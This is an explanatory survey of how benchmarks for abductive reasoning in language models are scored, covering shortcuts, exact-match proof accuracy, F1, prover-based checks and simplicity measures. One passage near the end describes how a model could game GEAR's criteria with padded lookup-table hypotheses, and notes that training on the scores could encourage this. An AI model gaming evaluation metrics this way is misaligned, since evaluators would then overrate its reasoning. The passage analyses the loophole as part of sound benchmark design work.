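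Young and colleagues trained a separate copy of T5 on each level, using items about animals, and tested each copy on all four levels. They also trained a model on confounded animal items and rephrased items about people. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training items | Initial | Shuffled | Rephrased | Confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100.0 | 99.3 | 48.0 | 28.8 |
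| Shuffled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.7 | 23.2 |
| Rephrased | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Confounded | 92.6 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Confounded animals and rephrased people | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The model trained on the initial items looks perfect on its own test set. Shuffling the sentences barely affects its score, but the score falls to 48.0% when the missing condition can appear anywhere in the rule, and to 28.8% with decoys. Testing only on the initial items would have suggested that the model had mastered this form of abduction.

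The model could have used a shortcut, which is to find the rule that mentions the observed attribute and copy the condition just before it. This always gives the right answer on the initial items, but only a third of the time on the rephrased items. The model's score of 48.0% on the rephrased items therefore suggests that it did something more, as Young and colleagues argue.

By the same argument, they expect the decoys to cut the shortcut's success by another factor of three, to about 11%. This seems too low, because one of the two decoys keeps the missing condition, as with "big" in the item about Fiona. A model that picked one of the three rules at random and copied its last condition would be right in two cases out of nine, or 22%. It would do better on rules about relations between animals, which have no decoys. A score of 28.8% is therefore about what the shortcut alone would produce,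 and only the result on the rephrased items is good evidence that a model does more than use the shortcut.

The model trained on confounded items has the opposite weakness. It scores 100% on items with decoys, but 6 to 7 points lower on items without them. Those items should be easier, so the model must have learned to rely on the decoys in some way.

Training on both animals and people largely removed these problems. The model in the last row of the table also scored 100.0% on rephrased items about people and 99.8% on confounded ones, although its training included people and decoys only separately. The other mixed model, trained on confounded people and the initial animal items, did less well, scoring 85.5% on confounded animals and 76.7% on rephrased ones. Variety in training helped both models, but only the first model's combination led to 99% or more on every set.

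The decoys also leave a clue to the answer. The generator that Young and colleagues adapted groups related words, such as "big", "strong", "high" and "huge", and gives each individual attributes from only one group. The replacement conditions come from other groups. In the item about Fiona, "big" is the only word in the three rules that belongs to the same group as "high", "strong" and "heavy" but is missing from the facts. A model could pick it by association, without working out which rule needs the fewest new facts. Replacing the words with meaningless symbols would remove this clue.

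### When the answer is right but the wording is wrong

The same experiments included a harder test, in which models trained only on examples about animals had to explain observations about people, or the reverse. Every model scored 0% on this test, but many of the answers marked wrong had the right content and only the wrong wording. For example, models trained on animals had learned to begin answers with "The", so they wrote "The Bob is small".

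Young and colleagues therefore rescored the answers in two ways. First, they forgave wording errors that left the intended answer clear, including extra or missing words, repetitions such as "The dog is is is is is small", wrong capital letters, missing spaces, and "the bobster" for Bob. Second, they required only the attribute to be correct, because the individual in the answer is always the one in the observation and so anyone could fill it in.

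The model trained on rephrased animal items scored 0% on rephrased items about people under strict scoring, 34.4% when harmless wording errors were forgiven, and 66.4% when only the attribute had to be right. Copying one of the correct rule's three conditions at random would score about 33%, so the model identified the missing condition fairly often.

The model trained on confounded items about people also had a strict score of 0% on rephrased animal items, and it scored just 4.9% when only the attribute had to be correct. The strict score therefore did not distinguish this model from one that usually found the right attribute.

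Ignoring the individual is fair in AbductionRules because the individual never varies within an item. It would not be fair in a theory with rules that connect individuals. If the cat hides when the dog is awake, "the cat is awake" has the right attribute but does not explain why the cat hides.

### Checks to run on the items

Most of the problems above could have been found before any model took the test, using little more than the prover and a few short programs.

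1. Recompute the gold answers with a second prover, preferably one that somebody else wrote, and work through a sample by hand. The missing answer in the example about Dave shows up within a minute of reading the rules.

2. Check that each theory is consistent, that it proves neither the observation nor its opposite, and that it stays consistent after adding each gold answer.

3. Read the English as a careful stranger would. A template may turn a formal rule about anything into a sentence about "people" or "animals", but the theory may never state that Dave is a person. Most readers will assume it. A very literal one could object that a second fact is missing.

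4. Count the items by number of gold answers and by proof depth. To measure a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 items at each depth, and 19 gives a margin of over 20 points.

5. Score some programs that do no reasoning, such as one that always answers "None" and one that copies the last condition of a matching rule. If either does well, the items need changing. It is also worth removing the facts, or the observation, to see whether a model can still guess the answer.

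6. Keep training and test theories apart. Clark and colleagues ensured that no theory appeared in both. A stricter check also looks for theories that become identical once the names and attributes are swapped, and applies to any worked examples in the prompt.

7. Measure how hard the theories are, since random generation tends to produce easy ones. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, converted RuleTaker's deduction questions into a form that a standard solver could process. For at least half of them, the solver never had to try out a truth value or backtrack. The researchers then built harder questions in the same style by choosing the ratio of rules to variables at which about half of all random theories are contradictory. Two models trained on RuleTaker fell from 97.5% and 98.7% on the standard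 questions to 57.7% and 59.6% on the hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on hard problems of a related kind did far better, averaging about 90% or more. The low scores therefore reflect what the RuleTaker models had practised on, and the easy test questions had concealed it.

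## Proof accuracy: how exact-match scoring works and why it is used

Once the makers of a test have listed the correct answers to each item, a program can score a model by looking for its answer on the list. In premise selection the listed answers are gold proofs, and the usual score is proof accuracy:

proof accuracy = (number of items whose generated proof equals any gold proof) / (number of items)

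Each item scores 1 or 0, with nothing in between. The formula does not mention abduction, and the metric comes from work on deduction.

### From deduction to abduction

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced proof accuracy for a system that reads a RuleTaker theory and a statement, decides whether the statement is true, and gives a proof. PRover represents the proof as a graph whose nodes are the facts and rules used in the proof. An arrow runs from a fact to the rule it helps to satisfy, or from one rule to another that needs its conclusion.

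Saha and colleagues scored these graphs in four ways. Node accuracy is the share of questions with exactly the right set of nodes, and edge accuracy is the same measure for arrows. Proof accuracy requires the whole graph to match, and if a question has several gold proofs, matching any one of them counts. Full accuracy also requires the true-or-false answer to be right. Proof accuracy and full accuracy were both 87.1% overall, because PRover almost never gave a correct proof with a wrong answer.

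Later papers did not use the metric's name consistently. Tafjord and colleagues scored ProofWriter's proofs by the same standard, under which a graph scores 0 unless it is perfect, but called it "full accuracy". In *multiPRover*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) kept that name but required a system to find every gold proof. Tang and colleagues applied the original definition of proof accuracy, nearly word for word, to abduction. Anyone comparing scores across these papers therefore has to check how the metric is defined in each.

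In PRover's task, proof accuracy scores a proof that accompanies a true-or-false answer, whereas in Tang and colleagues' abduction task the proof is the whole answer. PRover's test also includes statements that can't be derived from the theory, and for these the gold "proof" is a branch of the failed search. Tang and colleagues choose only observations that the theory entails, so every item has a real proof.

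Their proofs are also simpler, since each applies a single rule. The arrows can be drawn in only one way, so two graphs match if they contain the same rule and the same facts, in any order. Arrows matter more in long proofs. At depth five, PRover chose exactly the right nodes for 76.0% of questions but connected them correctly for only 65.1%.

### Five answers to one observation

In one of the family trees that Tang and colleagues print, Patrick and Emilia are both parents of Samuel and Alina, and Samuel is male. Suppose the observation is that Samuel is Alina's brother. Only one rule has a conclusion about brothers: if B is a parent of both A and C, and A is male, then A is the brother of C. Either Patrick or Emilia can be B, so there are two gold proofs.

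All five answers below cite the brother rule and differ only in their facts.

| Answer | Facts cited | Matches a gold proof? | Do the premises entail the observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrick is parent of Samuel; Patrick is parent of Alina; Samuel is male | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Emilia is parent of Samuel; Emilia is parent of Alina; Samuel is male | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Patrick is parent of Samuel; Patrick is parent of Alina | No | No |
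| 4 | The facts in answer 1; Emilia is parent of Samuel | No | Yes |
| 5 | Patrick is parent of Samuel; Emilia is parent of Alina; Samuel is male | No | No |

A model that gave these answers to five items of this form would have a proof accuracy of 2/5, or 40%. A check of whether the premises are sufficient would pass three of the five.

Answer 3 omits Samuel's sex, so its premises would also fit a sister. Answer 5 cites a different parent for each child, but the rule needs one person who is a parent of both. Given only the facts it cites, Samuel and Alina could be unrelated. Answer 4 contains a complete proof plus one unnecessary fact. It still fails under the logicians' definition, which requires an explanation to be minimal. Exact matching enforces this requirement without a separate check, because the gold proofs contain nothing unnecessary.

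### Why test makers use it

The most practical reason to use exact matching is that a short program can do the scoring and give the same result every time. Methods for scoring free-form answers are less predictable. For most tasks in *AbductionBench* in which models write their own explanations, Salimi and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the gold one. They read samples of its judgments and revised its instructions, but did not systematically measure its accuracy. Exact matching also produces errors, but they come from the gold list or the program that reads the answers, and anyone can inspect both.

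Random guessing also almost never works. With 28 rules and 35 facts, there are 28 × 6,545 = 183,260 possible answers made of one rule and three facts. Two of them are correct in the brother example, so a random guess succeeds about once in 92,000 tries. The tree printed in the paper has 63 facts, which raises the number of possible answers to 1,111,908. The stated figure of about 35 facts probably leaves out who is male and who is female.

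Few models would guess blindly, so a better baseline than one in 92,000 is the success rate of a crude program that picks the only rule about brothers and then chooses three facts at random from those that mention Samuel or Alina. The printed tree has eight such facts, which make 56 sets of three. Two of those sets are right, so the program would succeed once in 28 tries, or 3.6% of the time, without checking how the facts fit together. That is still far below the 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

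The third reason is that proof accuracy exposes right answers that come without right reasons. PRover and ProofWriter were tested on the same deduction questions, with these results:

| Depth | PRover: answers correct (%) | PRover: proofs correct (%) | ProofWriter: answers correct (%) | ProofWriter: proofs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
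| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.4 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 99.3 | 86.4 |

PRover and ProofWriter answer questions equally accurately, regardless of depth, but they differ in how often their proofs are correct. At depth five, both answered 99.3% of questions correctly, but PRover gave correct proofs for only 65.1% and ProofWriter for 86.4%.

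The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy can be much wider when a system meets proofs longer than those it trained on. Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of ProofWriter that writes the whole proof at once on questions up to depth three. On depth-five questions under the open-world assumption, it got 93.7% of answers right but only 35.1% of proofs. Scoring only the answers would have missed most of the proof errors.

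This does not establish that the systems reached their answers by faulty reasoning. PRover computes its answer and its proof in separate modules on top of a shared language model, so the proof is not a record of how it got the answer. Tafjord and colleagues raised the same concern about their own system, ProofWriter, when it generates a whole proof at once. To test it, they gave ProofWriter each step of a proof as a separate question and checked whether it confirmed the step's conclusion. For the version trained up to depth three, only 16.4% of depth-five questions had a proof that was both correct and confirmed in this way, while 35.1% had a proof that matched a gold proof. After training on depth-five questions, the two figures were nearly equal, at 90.8% and 91.4%. An exact match is therefore good evidence that a model can produce the proof, but weaker evidence that it would confirm each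 step when tested separately.

### Correct proofs that are not on the list

Exact matching is reliable only if the gold list includes every correct proof. Some ProofWriter questions have over 3,000 proofs, so scoring against a list with just one of them would mark nearly every correct answer wrong.

The family trees have a milder version of this problem. Of the 28 rules, 16 trace a relation through a shared ancestor, as the brother rule does. In the printed tree, everyone with a listed parent has two, so an observation that relies on one of these rules normally has at least two gold proofs. If the list of gold proofs included only one of the two, a flawless model that chose a parent at random would score 50% on those items. Accepting any gold proof makes the metric fair here, provided the list is complete.

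A wording error in the rules can make a proof correct even though the gold list omits it. Tang and colleagues print the theory in both logical notation and English. The logical version of the brother rule is right, but the English version ends "then A is brother of D", although D appears nowhere else in the rule. All 28 English rules have the same kind of error. Read literally, the brother rule makes any man with a listed parent the brother of everybody. Answer 5, which mixes the parents, would then be sufficient, but a program using the intended gold list would still mark it wrong. Most readers, and probably most models, will guess the intended meaning, and the error may be confined to the printed example. It is still a good reason to generate the gold list from the same text given to the model, or at least to read that text closely.

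### Needless premises and near misses

Saha and colleagues analyzed the errors in PRover's proofs at depth five, where 24% of questions had a wrong set of nodes. Of these wrong sets, 42% contained only part of the gold set, and 25% contained the whole gold set plus something extra. This second group makes up about 6% of all depth-five questions. If scoring had allowed unneeded premises, node accuracy at this depth would have risen from 76% to about 82%.

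Some penalty for extra premises is necessary, because a model that cited every fact and rule in the theory would otherwise always be right. The penalty need not be as severe as a score of zero.

Exact-match scoring is also usually criticized as too harsh on near misses. Saha and colleagues report that PRover correctly predicted an average of 6 of the 7 arrows in a depth-five proof, while its proof accuracy was only 65.1%. But if the average proof lacks one arrow and about two thirds of proofs lack none, the remaining third must lack an average of nearly three, so many of the failures probably involved more than one mistake.

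One way to give partial credit is the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the premises cited that belong to the gold proof, and recall is the share of the gold proof that the model cited:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The three failed answers about Samuel would all get high F1 scores if each were compared with the gold proof through Patrick, counting the rule as a premise. Answer 3, which omits "Samuel is male", has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 is 0.86. Answer 4, which includes an extra fact, scores 0.89, and Answer 5, which mixes the parents, scores 0.75. Yet Answers 3 and 5 do not explain the observation. The best argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that a proof fails if it lacks even one necessary premise, but F1 still gives it most of the credit.

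Giving partial credit for matching words is even more generous. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on AbductionRules. It gave the right missing fact for 20.0% of items, but its token F1, which measures word overlap with the gold answer, was 73.6. "The squirrel is kind" shares three of its four words with "The squirrel is smart", so a model that always named the right animal but the wrong attribute could score about 75.

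### Reading the answer

The scoring program must also identify what the model answered. Exact sentence matching can fail badly here. AbductionRules models, for example, scored 0% largely because of their wording. Tang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by numbering the rules and facts and asking the model for the numbers. The program then compares an answer such as "L2, F11, F54, F55" with the gold list, so spelling and grammar don't affect the score.

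Using numbers also causes smaller problems. A model that writes out its reasoning first may mention numbers that are not part of its final answer, or leave some out until the end. One of the worked examples in Tang and colleagues' prompts starts with rule L4 and fact F17 as the explanation for a statement about Stefan and Emily. It later adds F61, a fact about Stefan that the rule also requires, and gives the complete answer in the last line. A program that took the first numbers it found would mark this correct answer wrong.

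A proof can also cite the correct number but misstate the fact. A worked example that ChatGPT wrote for the deduction task cites F47 for the claim that Thomas is Amelie's parent, but in the theory, F47 is the fact that Elena is her parent. A program that reads only numbers cannot detect this kind of error, and in another item it could give credit for a fact that the model had misread.

An answer the parser can't read, a proof with a missing premise and a proof with an unnecessary premise all score zero, but they need different fixes. Counting each kind of failure takes little extra work and would let readers see whether a low score is due to poor reasoning or a poor parser.

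### When there are several answers to find

Proof accuracy requires only one proof, even when several exist. ProofWriter's abduction task requires a list of every missing fact, so Tafjord and colleagues score the whole list, using set-level exact match and F1. Set-level exact match is 1 if the model's list contains all the gold answers and no others, and 0 otherwise. F1 is calculated as it is for premises, except that precision and recall count whole answers.

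In the theory about the quiet cat, the facts "the cat is small" and "the cat is young" could each explain why the cat is shy. The table also includes a score for tests that ask for one answer and accept any on the list, which is how proof accuracy works.

| Model's answer | Single-answer match | Set-level exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Small, young | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |
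| Small, young, shy | Not applicable | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer "small" scores 1, 0 or 0.67, depending on the scoring method. The 0.67 is its F1 score, calculated from a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2 as 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5. Which method is appropriate depends on the instructions. A zero would be unfair if they ask for one explanation, but if they ask for all of them, the model has missed half. The list in the third row is padded with "shy", which only repeats the observation, yet its F1 is higher than that of a list that omits a correct answer.

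PRover's score depends on whether its proofs are compared with any one gold proof or with all of them. On a test with questions up to depth five, it gave one proof per question, and that proof matched a gold proof 87.1% of the time. When Saha, Yadav and Bansal scored PRover against the full list of gold proofs, its F1 was 84.7% and its set-level score was 81.2%. About 87% of the questions have a single gold proof, so a system that gives one proof per question could not have scored much above 87% on the set-level measure, even if every proof were correct.

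Asking for every proof is useful because a statement can be both listed among the facts and derivable from rules. A system asked for only one proof can then earn full credit by citing the fact, without showing whether it could have found the derivation. But making a system list more proofs does not necessarily help. A variant of PRover that always gave three proofs per question found 86.7% of the gold proofs, but only a third of its proofs were correct, and its set-level score was zero.

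Longer lists widen the gap between the two scores. On the abduction test D5-Ab, where items have 1.2 missing facts on average, ProofWriter had an F1 of 97.3 and a set-level score of 93.5%. Tafjord and colleagues also had a version of the system list everything that a theory entails, about ten statements per theory in the hardest set. Its F1 there was 94.5, but its set-level score was 44.6%. The individual statements were nearly as reliable as in the abduction test, but a longer list is more likely to contain at least one mistake.

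Recent models face the same penalty. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues posed several tasks in two versions, one asking for a single answer and the other for all answers that apply. Every model scored lower on the second version, by 10.6 percentage points on average. Some of that drop must come from the scoring, since a model that picks one correct option but misses another scores zero.

The two scores can rank models differently. In the survey's run of ProofWriter's abduction task, Qwen2.5 72B gave exactly the right list for 9.7% of items, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3 32B, but its F1 score was lower (26.5 versus 30.5). Qwen3 32B apparently found more of the missing facts but more often left one out or added a wrong one. Qwen2.5 72B did better for someone who needs a complete list of possible causes, but Qwen3 32B may be more useful to someone who will check each suggestion anyway.

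## Checking an explanation by proof, and scoring its simplicity

A scoring program does not need a list of correct answers if it can check each answer by proof. It adds the model's explanation to the theory, and a theorem prover or solver tests whether the observation now follows. This verification-based scoring accepts any explanation that works, including ones the test's makers did not think of. Its main weakness is that many of these explanations are poor, so two recent tests, InAbHyD and ABD, also measure how simple each explanation is.

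### From an English answer to a verdict

Take the quiet cat again. The cat is quiet, things that are quiet and small are shy, and young things are small. The observation is that the cat is shy, and a model answers "The cat is young". The program then works through five steps:

1. Parse the answer into logic, here young(cat).
2. Add it to the theory.
3. Test that the observation follows. The prover assumes that the cat is not shy and looks for a contradiction. It finds one, so the enlarged theory entails that the cat is shy.
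4. Test that the enlarged theory is consistent.
5. Exclude trivial answers. "The cat is shy" would pass every other test.

Parsing causes the most trouble. Most people would accept "It's a kitten", but the program has to reject it because this theory has no word for kittens and no rule that they are young. Sun and Saparov report a case where the correct answer is "Frank is a lompee" (an invented category) and the model wrote "Lompee is Frank". A lenient parser could swap the words back, but doing the same with rules would be a mistake. "Rompuses are dalpists" means something different from the correct "Dalpists are rompuses", though it would get a perfect word-overlap score because it contains exactly the same words.

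Test makers can ask for answers in a formal notation instead of English, but models make mistakes in that too. In Batzoglou's test of missing exceptions, the program could not read 3.4% of answers. It repaired a further 1.3% that lacked only closing brackets at the end. Another 21.7% were readable but failed the logical check, so about one failure in seven came from syntax. The repair mattered most for GPT-5.4, which gave valid answers to 85% of items with it and 80% without. Repairing brackets seems fair as long as the paper reports results with and without the repair, as Batzoglou's does.

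An average over many models can hide a serious formatting problem in one of them. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write hypotheses as short programs, and Llama 3.1 8B followed the required format only 15% of the time. Further training raised this to 97%, but only 2% of its hypotheses then fitted the observations, so the formatting errors had hidden very little ability.

The later steps are more mechanical, but each can still go wrong. The program has to use the same open-world or closed-world convention as the prompt when it adds an answer to the theory. The prover may run out of time when it tests whether the observation follows, because no program can settle this question for every theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"). A timeout does not show that the answer is wrong, so the results should list timeouts separately.

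The consistency test rejects answers such as "The cat is not quiet". This contradicts a stated fact, and a classical prover can prove anything from a contradiction, including that the cat is shy. A ban on trivial answers is easy to get around if it covers only the observation's exact wording. If answers may be rules, a model can write "If the cat is quiet, it is shy", which adds almost nothing to the observation.

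### How large a step may a proof take?

When a model writes out a proof as well as an answer, the scorer must decide how much each step may skip. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) addresses this problem for deduction with a test called PrOntoQA, in which a model decides whether a statement is true or false and writes out its reasoning. A program parses each sentence of the reasoning back into logic, using the small grammar that generated the questions. Any step it cannot parse counts as incorrect.

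Suppose that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The gold proof that Fae is not herbivorous first concludes that Fae is a carnivore. A model might leave that step out. It might instead combine the two rules into "cats are not herbivorous" and apply the new rule to Fae. Saparov and He defined four measures:

- Strict proof accuracy rejects both shortcuts.
- "Skip" proof accuracy allows the missing step.
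- Broad proof accuracy allows the combined rule.
- Valid proof accuracy allows both.

They compared these measures with the share of correct true-or-false answers in 48 experiments on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. Valid proof accuracy correlated best with answer accuracy and strict proof accuracy correlated poorly, so they concluded that strict scoring may underestimate a model's reasoning. This correlation is not very strong evidence, because models can guess true-or-false answers. A better reason to score leniently is that both shortcuts are logically sound.

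In the same analysis, only 5.9% of InstructGPT's steps were invalid on problems with five steps and invented categories. When its proofs failed, the first departure from the gold proof was usually a valid but useless step, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal. These models are long obsolete, but the distinction between valid and useful steps still matters in abduction, because a whole explanation can be valid but useless.

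### Explanations that are too many or too narrow

Suppose that rats and squirrels are rodents, Jack and Noah are rats, and Oliver is a squirrel. The observations are that Jack, Noah and Oliver are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains them, but so does the pair "All rats are mammals" and "All squirrels are mammals", and so does repeating the three observations. A prover that tests only whether the observations follow from an explanation accepts all of these answers.

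Sun and Saparov designed InAbHyD to tell such answers apart. To make an item, they generate a tree of invented categories, in which each category belongs to the one above it, and give each category three properties and three named members. They then hide some of these facts and rules, which become the gold answers. For each hidden fact or rule, they include about three observations that depend on it. The observations for a hidden rule cover members of the rule's category and of categories below it, so that no narrower rule explains them all.

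They score the model's hypotheses in three ways. Strong accuracy requires an exact match with the gold answers, and weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation. The third measure, quality, implements Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better when other things are equal:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per gold hypothesis)

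A "use" is one appearance of the hypothesis as a premise in a proof of an observation. Quality is zero if any observation is unexplained. In the rodent example, the gold hypothesis is "All rodents are mammals", which has three uses.

| Proposed hypotheses | Uses | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rodents are mammals | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All rodents are mammals; all rats are mammals | 3 + 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
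| All rats are mammals; all squirrels are mammals | 2 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Jack is a mammal; Noah is a mammal; Oliver is a mammal | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All rats are mammals | – | – | 0 |

The fourth row shows why a high weak accuracy can be misleading. A program that copied the observations would have a weak accuracy of 100% and, on most items, a quality of about a third. A model with a weak accuracy below 100% therefore scores worse on that measure than copying would, and only the other two measures can show that a model has done more than copy.

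Quality also lowers the score of narrow hypotheses but not of overly broad ones. If the theory also stated that rodents are animals, "All animals are mammals" would have three uses and a quality of 1, although it wrongly implies that all fish are mammals. When a test item hides only one rule, that rule concerns the top category, so no broader rule is available. When an item hides several statements, a broader rule is sometimes available. In one printed item, three gergits are moderate and the gold answer is "Every gergit is moderate". Gergits are dalpists, so "Every dalpist is moderate" would explain the same observations with no loss of quality, though strong accuracy would reject it.

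The formula can even give a higher score to an explanation that makes proofs longer than necessary. In another printed item, the gold answers are that dalpists are rompuses, dalpists are rainy, and Jerry is a dalpist. The proofs use these hypotheses ten times in total. Suppose a model replaces the second with "Rompuses are rainy". Each of the three proofs about rain now also needs the rule that dalpists are rompuses, which raises the total to 13 and the quality to 1.3. The number of hypotheses is a reasonable measure of parsimony, but the number of uses also rises when the proofs get longer.

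The first version of the paper, titled *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, tested Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each setting had 100 items. With one hidden statement and a single category, every model scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew to four levels, more on some tasks than others. On the largest trees, Gemma's weak accuracy was nearly 50% when the missing statement was a fact about membership, and around 10% when it was a rule placing one category inside another. Sun and Saparov suggest that finding a missing membership fact may require only a search for a category with the observed property, without understanding the tree.

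Items with several hidden statements were much harder. From one level to two, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o dropped from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, an item had about 47 stated premises, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden statements. All the models still had weak accuracy of at least 20%, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

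The errors included rules written backwards, observations repeated as hypotheses, and unnecessary narrow rules added to a correct general one. The last two can count as correct under weak accuracy, which helps explain why weak accuracy was so much higher than quality. The models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Counting exceptions with a solver

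Simplicity is even more important when the missing premise is an exception. Batzoglou's test, ABD, measures how far a model's exceptions exceed the minimum.

A street has four lawns in a row, A to D. Only B has a sprinkler, and A and D are steep. The default rule is that a lawn next to one with a sprinkler is wet unless it is exceptional. C is wet, as expected, but A is dry, so at least one lawn, A, must be exceptional.

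| Proposed definition of "exceptional" | Lawns marked | Valid? | Extra exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | A, D | Yes | 1 |
| Steep and next to a lawn with a sprinkler | A | Yes | 0 |
| Any lawn | A, B, C, D | Yes | 3 |
| Has a sprinkler | B | No | – |
| Dry and next to a lawn with a sprinkler | A | Yes | 0 |

The last definition gets a perfect score even though it only restates that A breaks the rule. ABD can exclude such answers by limiting which predicates the model may use. In a prompt that Batzoglou prints, the model may use the predicates in the rule's condition but not those in its conclusion. Here, that would mean banning any mention of whether a lawn is wet or dry.

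ABD's items use letters for properties and relations, so everyday knowledge can't help the model. Each item shows the model several "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, with two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. Under one default rule, anything related by R to an object with property P has property Q, unless it is exceptional. The model has to write one formula that defines the exceptions in all the worlds. The worlds are small enough for a solver called Z3 to check every object and decide exactly whether the formula is valid. Z3 also finds the smallest number of exceptions that would repair each world.

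It may be impossible for the model to reach that minimum, because the solver can choose exceptions separately in each world, but the model needs a single formula for all worlds. The count of extra exceptions can therefore make a model look worse than it is.

The 600 items come in three types. The first uses the closed-world assumption, and the other two leave some relations unknown, such as whether lawn A is next to lawn B. In the lenient "partial" type, a definition passes if it works under at least one way of filling in the unknowns, so a model could mark no lawns and assume that A and B are not neighbours. In the "skeptical" type, the definition has to work under every way of filling them in, and the solver counts exceptions in the worst case.

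Batzoglou generated many of the items from a planted exception rule, then added worlds until simple alternative formulas failed or needed too many exceptions. Each item also has five unseen worlds from the same generator, without this filtering. Eleven models were tested between January and March 2026, and the table shows seven of them. Extra exceptions are counted per world, for valid answers only, and formula size is the number of symbols.

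| Model | Valid on shown worlds (%) | Extra exceptions, shown | Formula size | Valid on unseen worlds (%) | Extra exceptions, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2 | 2.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7 | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9 | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6 | 2.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2 | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2 | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8 | 1.37 |
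| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5 | 1.84 | 11.1 | 64.8 | 2.85 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 4.01 |

The best models nearly solved the test when judged by validity alone, but even they used more exceptions than necessary. In the fully observed items, Opus 4.6 marked about 2.5 objects per world as exceptions, when about 1.3 would have been enough.

GPT-5.4 came much closer to the minimum, but its formulas were about five times as long as those of the other strong models. Only 28.5% of its formulas that worked on the shown worlds also worked on the unseen ones, compared with 86.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Batzoglou's explanation is that very long formulas tend to split the exceptions into special cases that fit the shown worlds, without capturing what the exceptions have in common. On items where several models gave valid answers, formulas no longer than the planted rule worked on unseen worlds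 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones.

GPT-5.4 may also have been following its instructions. The printed prompt ranks validity first, fewer exceptions second and short formulas third, as a tie-breaker. A long formula is therefore better than a short one if both are valid and the long one has one fewer exception. The prompt also states that the formula will be tested on unseen worlds, which is a reason to avoid special cases, but it doesn't specify how much they would count.

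Batzoglou distinguishes two kinds of failure on unseen worlds. In the fully observed and partial items, formulas that stayed valid usually needed about one more extra exception per world. In the skeptical items, the number of extra exceptions rose little, but many formulas became invalid. Most of the strong models fit this pattern well. Opus 4.6 fits it less well because its validity on unseen worlds was similar in the partial items (51%) and the skeptical ones (49%).

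Exact matching with the planted rule would have been a bad way to score this test. In the fully observed and partial items, it would have rejected the 56.8% of GPT-5.4's valid answers that used fewer exceptions than that rule. But measuring only validity and the number of exceptions on the shown worlds would have missed GPT-5.4's weakness on unseen worlds.

### Scoring by criteria or by a judge model

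Sometimes the aim is to see how many different hypotheses a model can think of. GEAR scores whole sets of hypotheses for this purpose. Each hypothesis is a program that turns an input into an output, and He and colleagues apply three criteria:

- Consistency: the program reproduces every observation.
- Generalizability: it gives an output for a large share of a fixed sample of inputs.
- Diversity: the hypotheses in the set make different predictions.

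Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. "Reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" and "always output 1" are all consistent with these observations. For the input 7, the first rule predicts 7 and the other two predict 1, so testing 7 would help decide between them. A lookup table that stores only the three observations is also consistent, but it scores badly on generalizability because it predicts nothing else.

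One measure of diversity is the average number of different outputs the hypotheses give per input. If two hypotheses agree on two of three inputs, this average is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 4/3. A second measure compares the hypotheses' whole sets of predictions. These two hypotheses make four distinct predictions and share two of them, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

He and colleagues ran nine models on four collections of puzzles about lists, objects and grids. Of 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 were consistent with the observations. They report that scoring against gold answers marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong. This criticism is fair if a model saw only one or two observations, since many rules would fit them. It is less convincing when applied to hidden test cases, because a hypothesis that fails on further observations is wrong.

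GEAR's criteria also leave out simplicity. A model could store the three observations in a lookup table and output 2 for every other number, then submit more hypotheses that use the same table but output 3, 4 and so on instead of 2. These hypotheses would all be consistent, give an output for every number and disagree with each other on every number outside the table. They would therefore score extremely well without explaining the observations. Few models are likely to do this unprompted, but training on the scores could encourage it.

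The criteria are also hard to apply to hypotheses written in ordinary English. He and colleagues point out that a scorer would need a reliable way to work out what each hypothesis predicts and whether two hypotheses mean the same thing. At present both steps would probably depend on another language model, whose output can vary from run to run.

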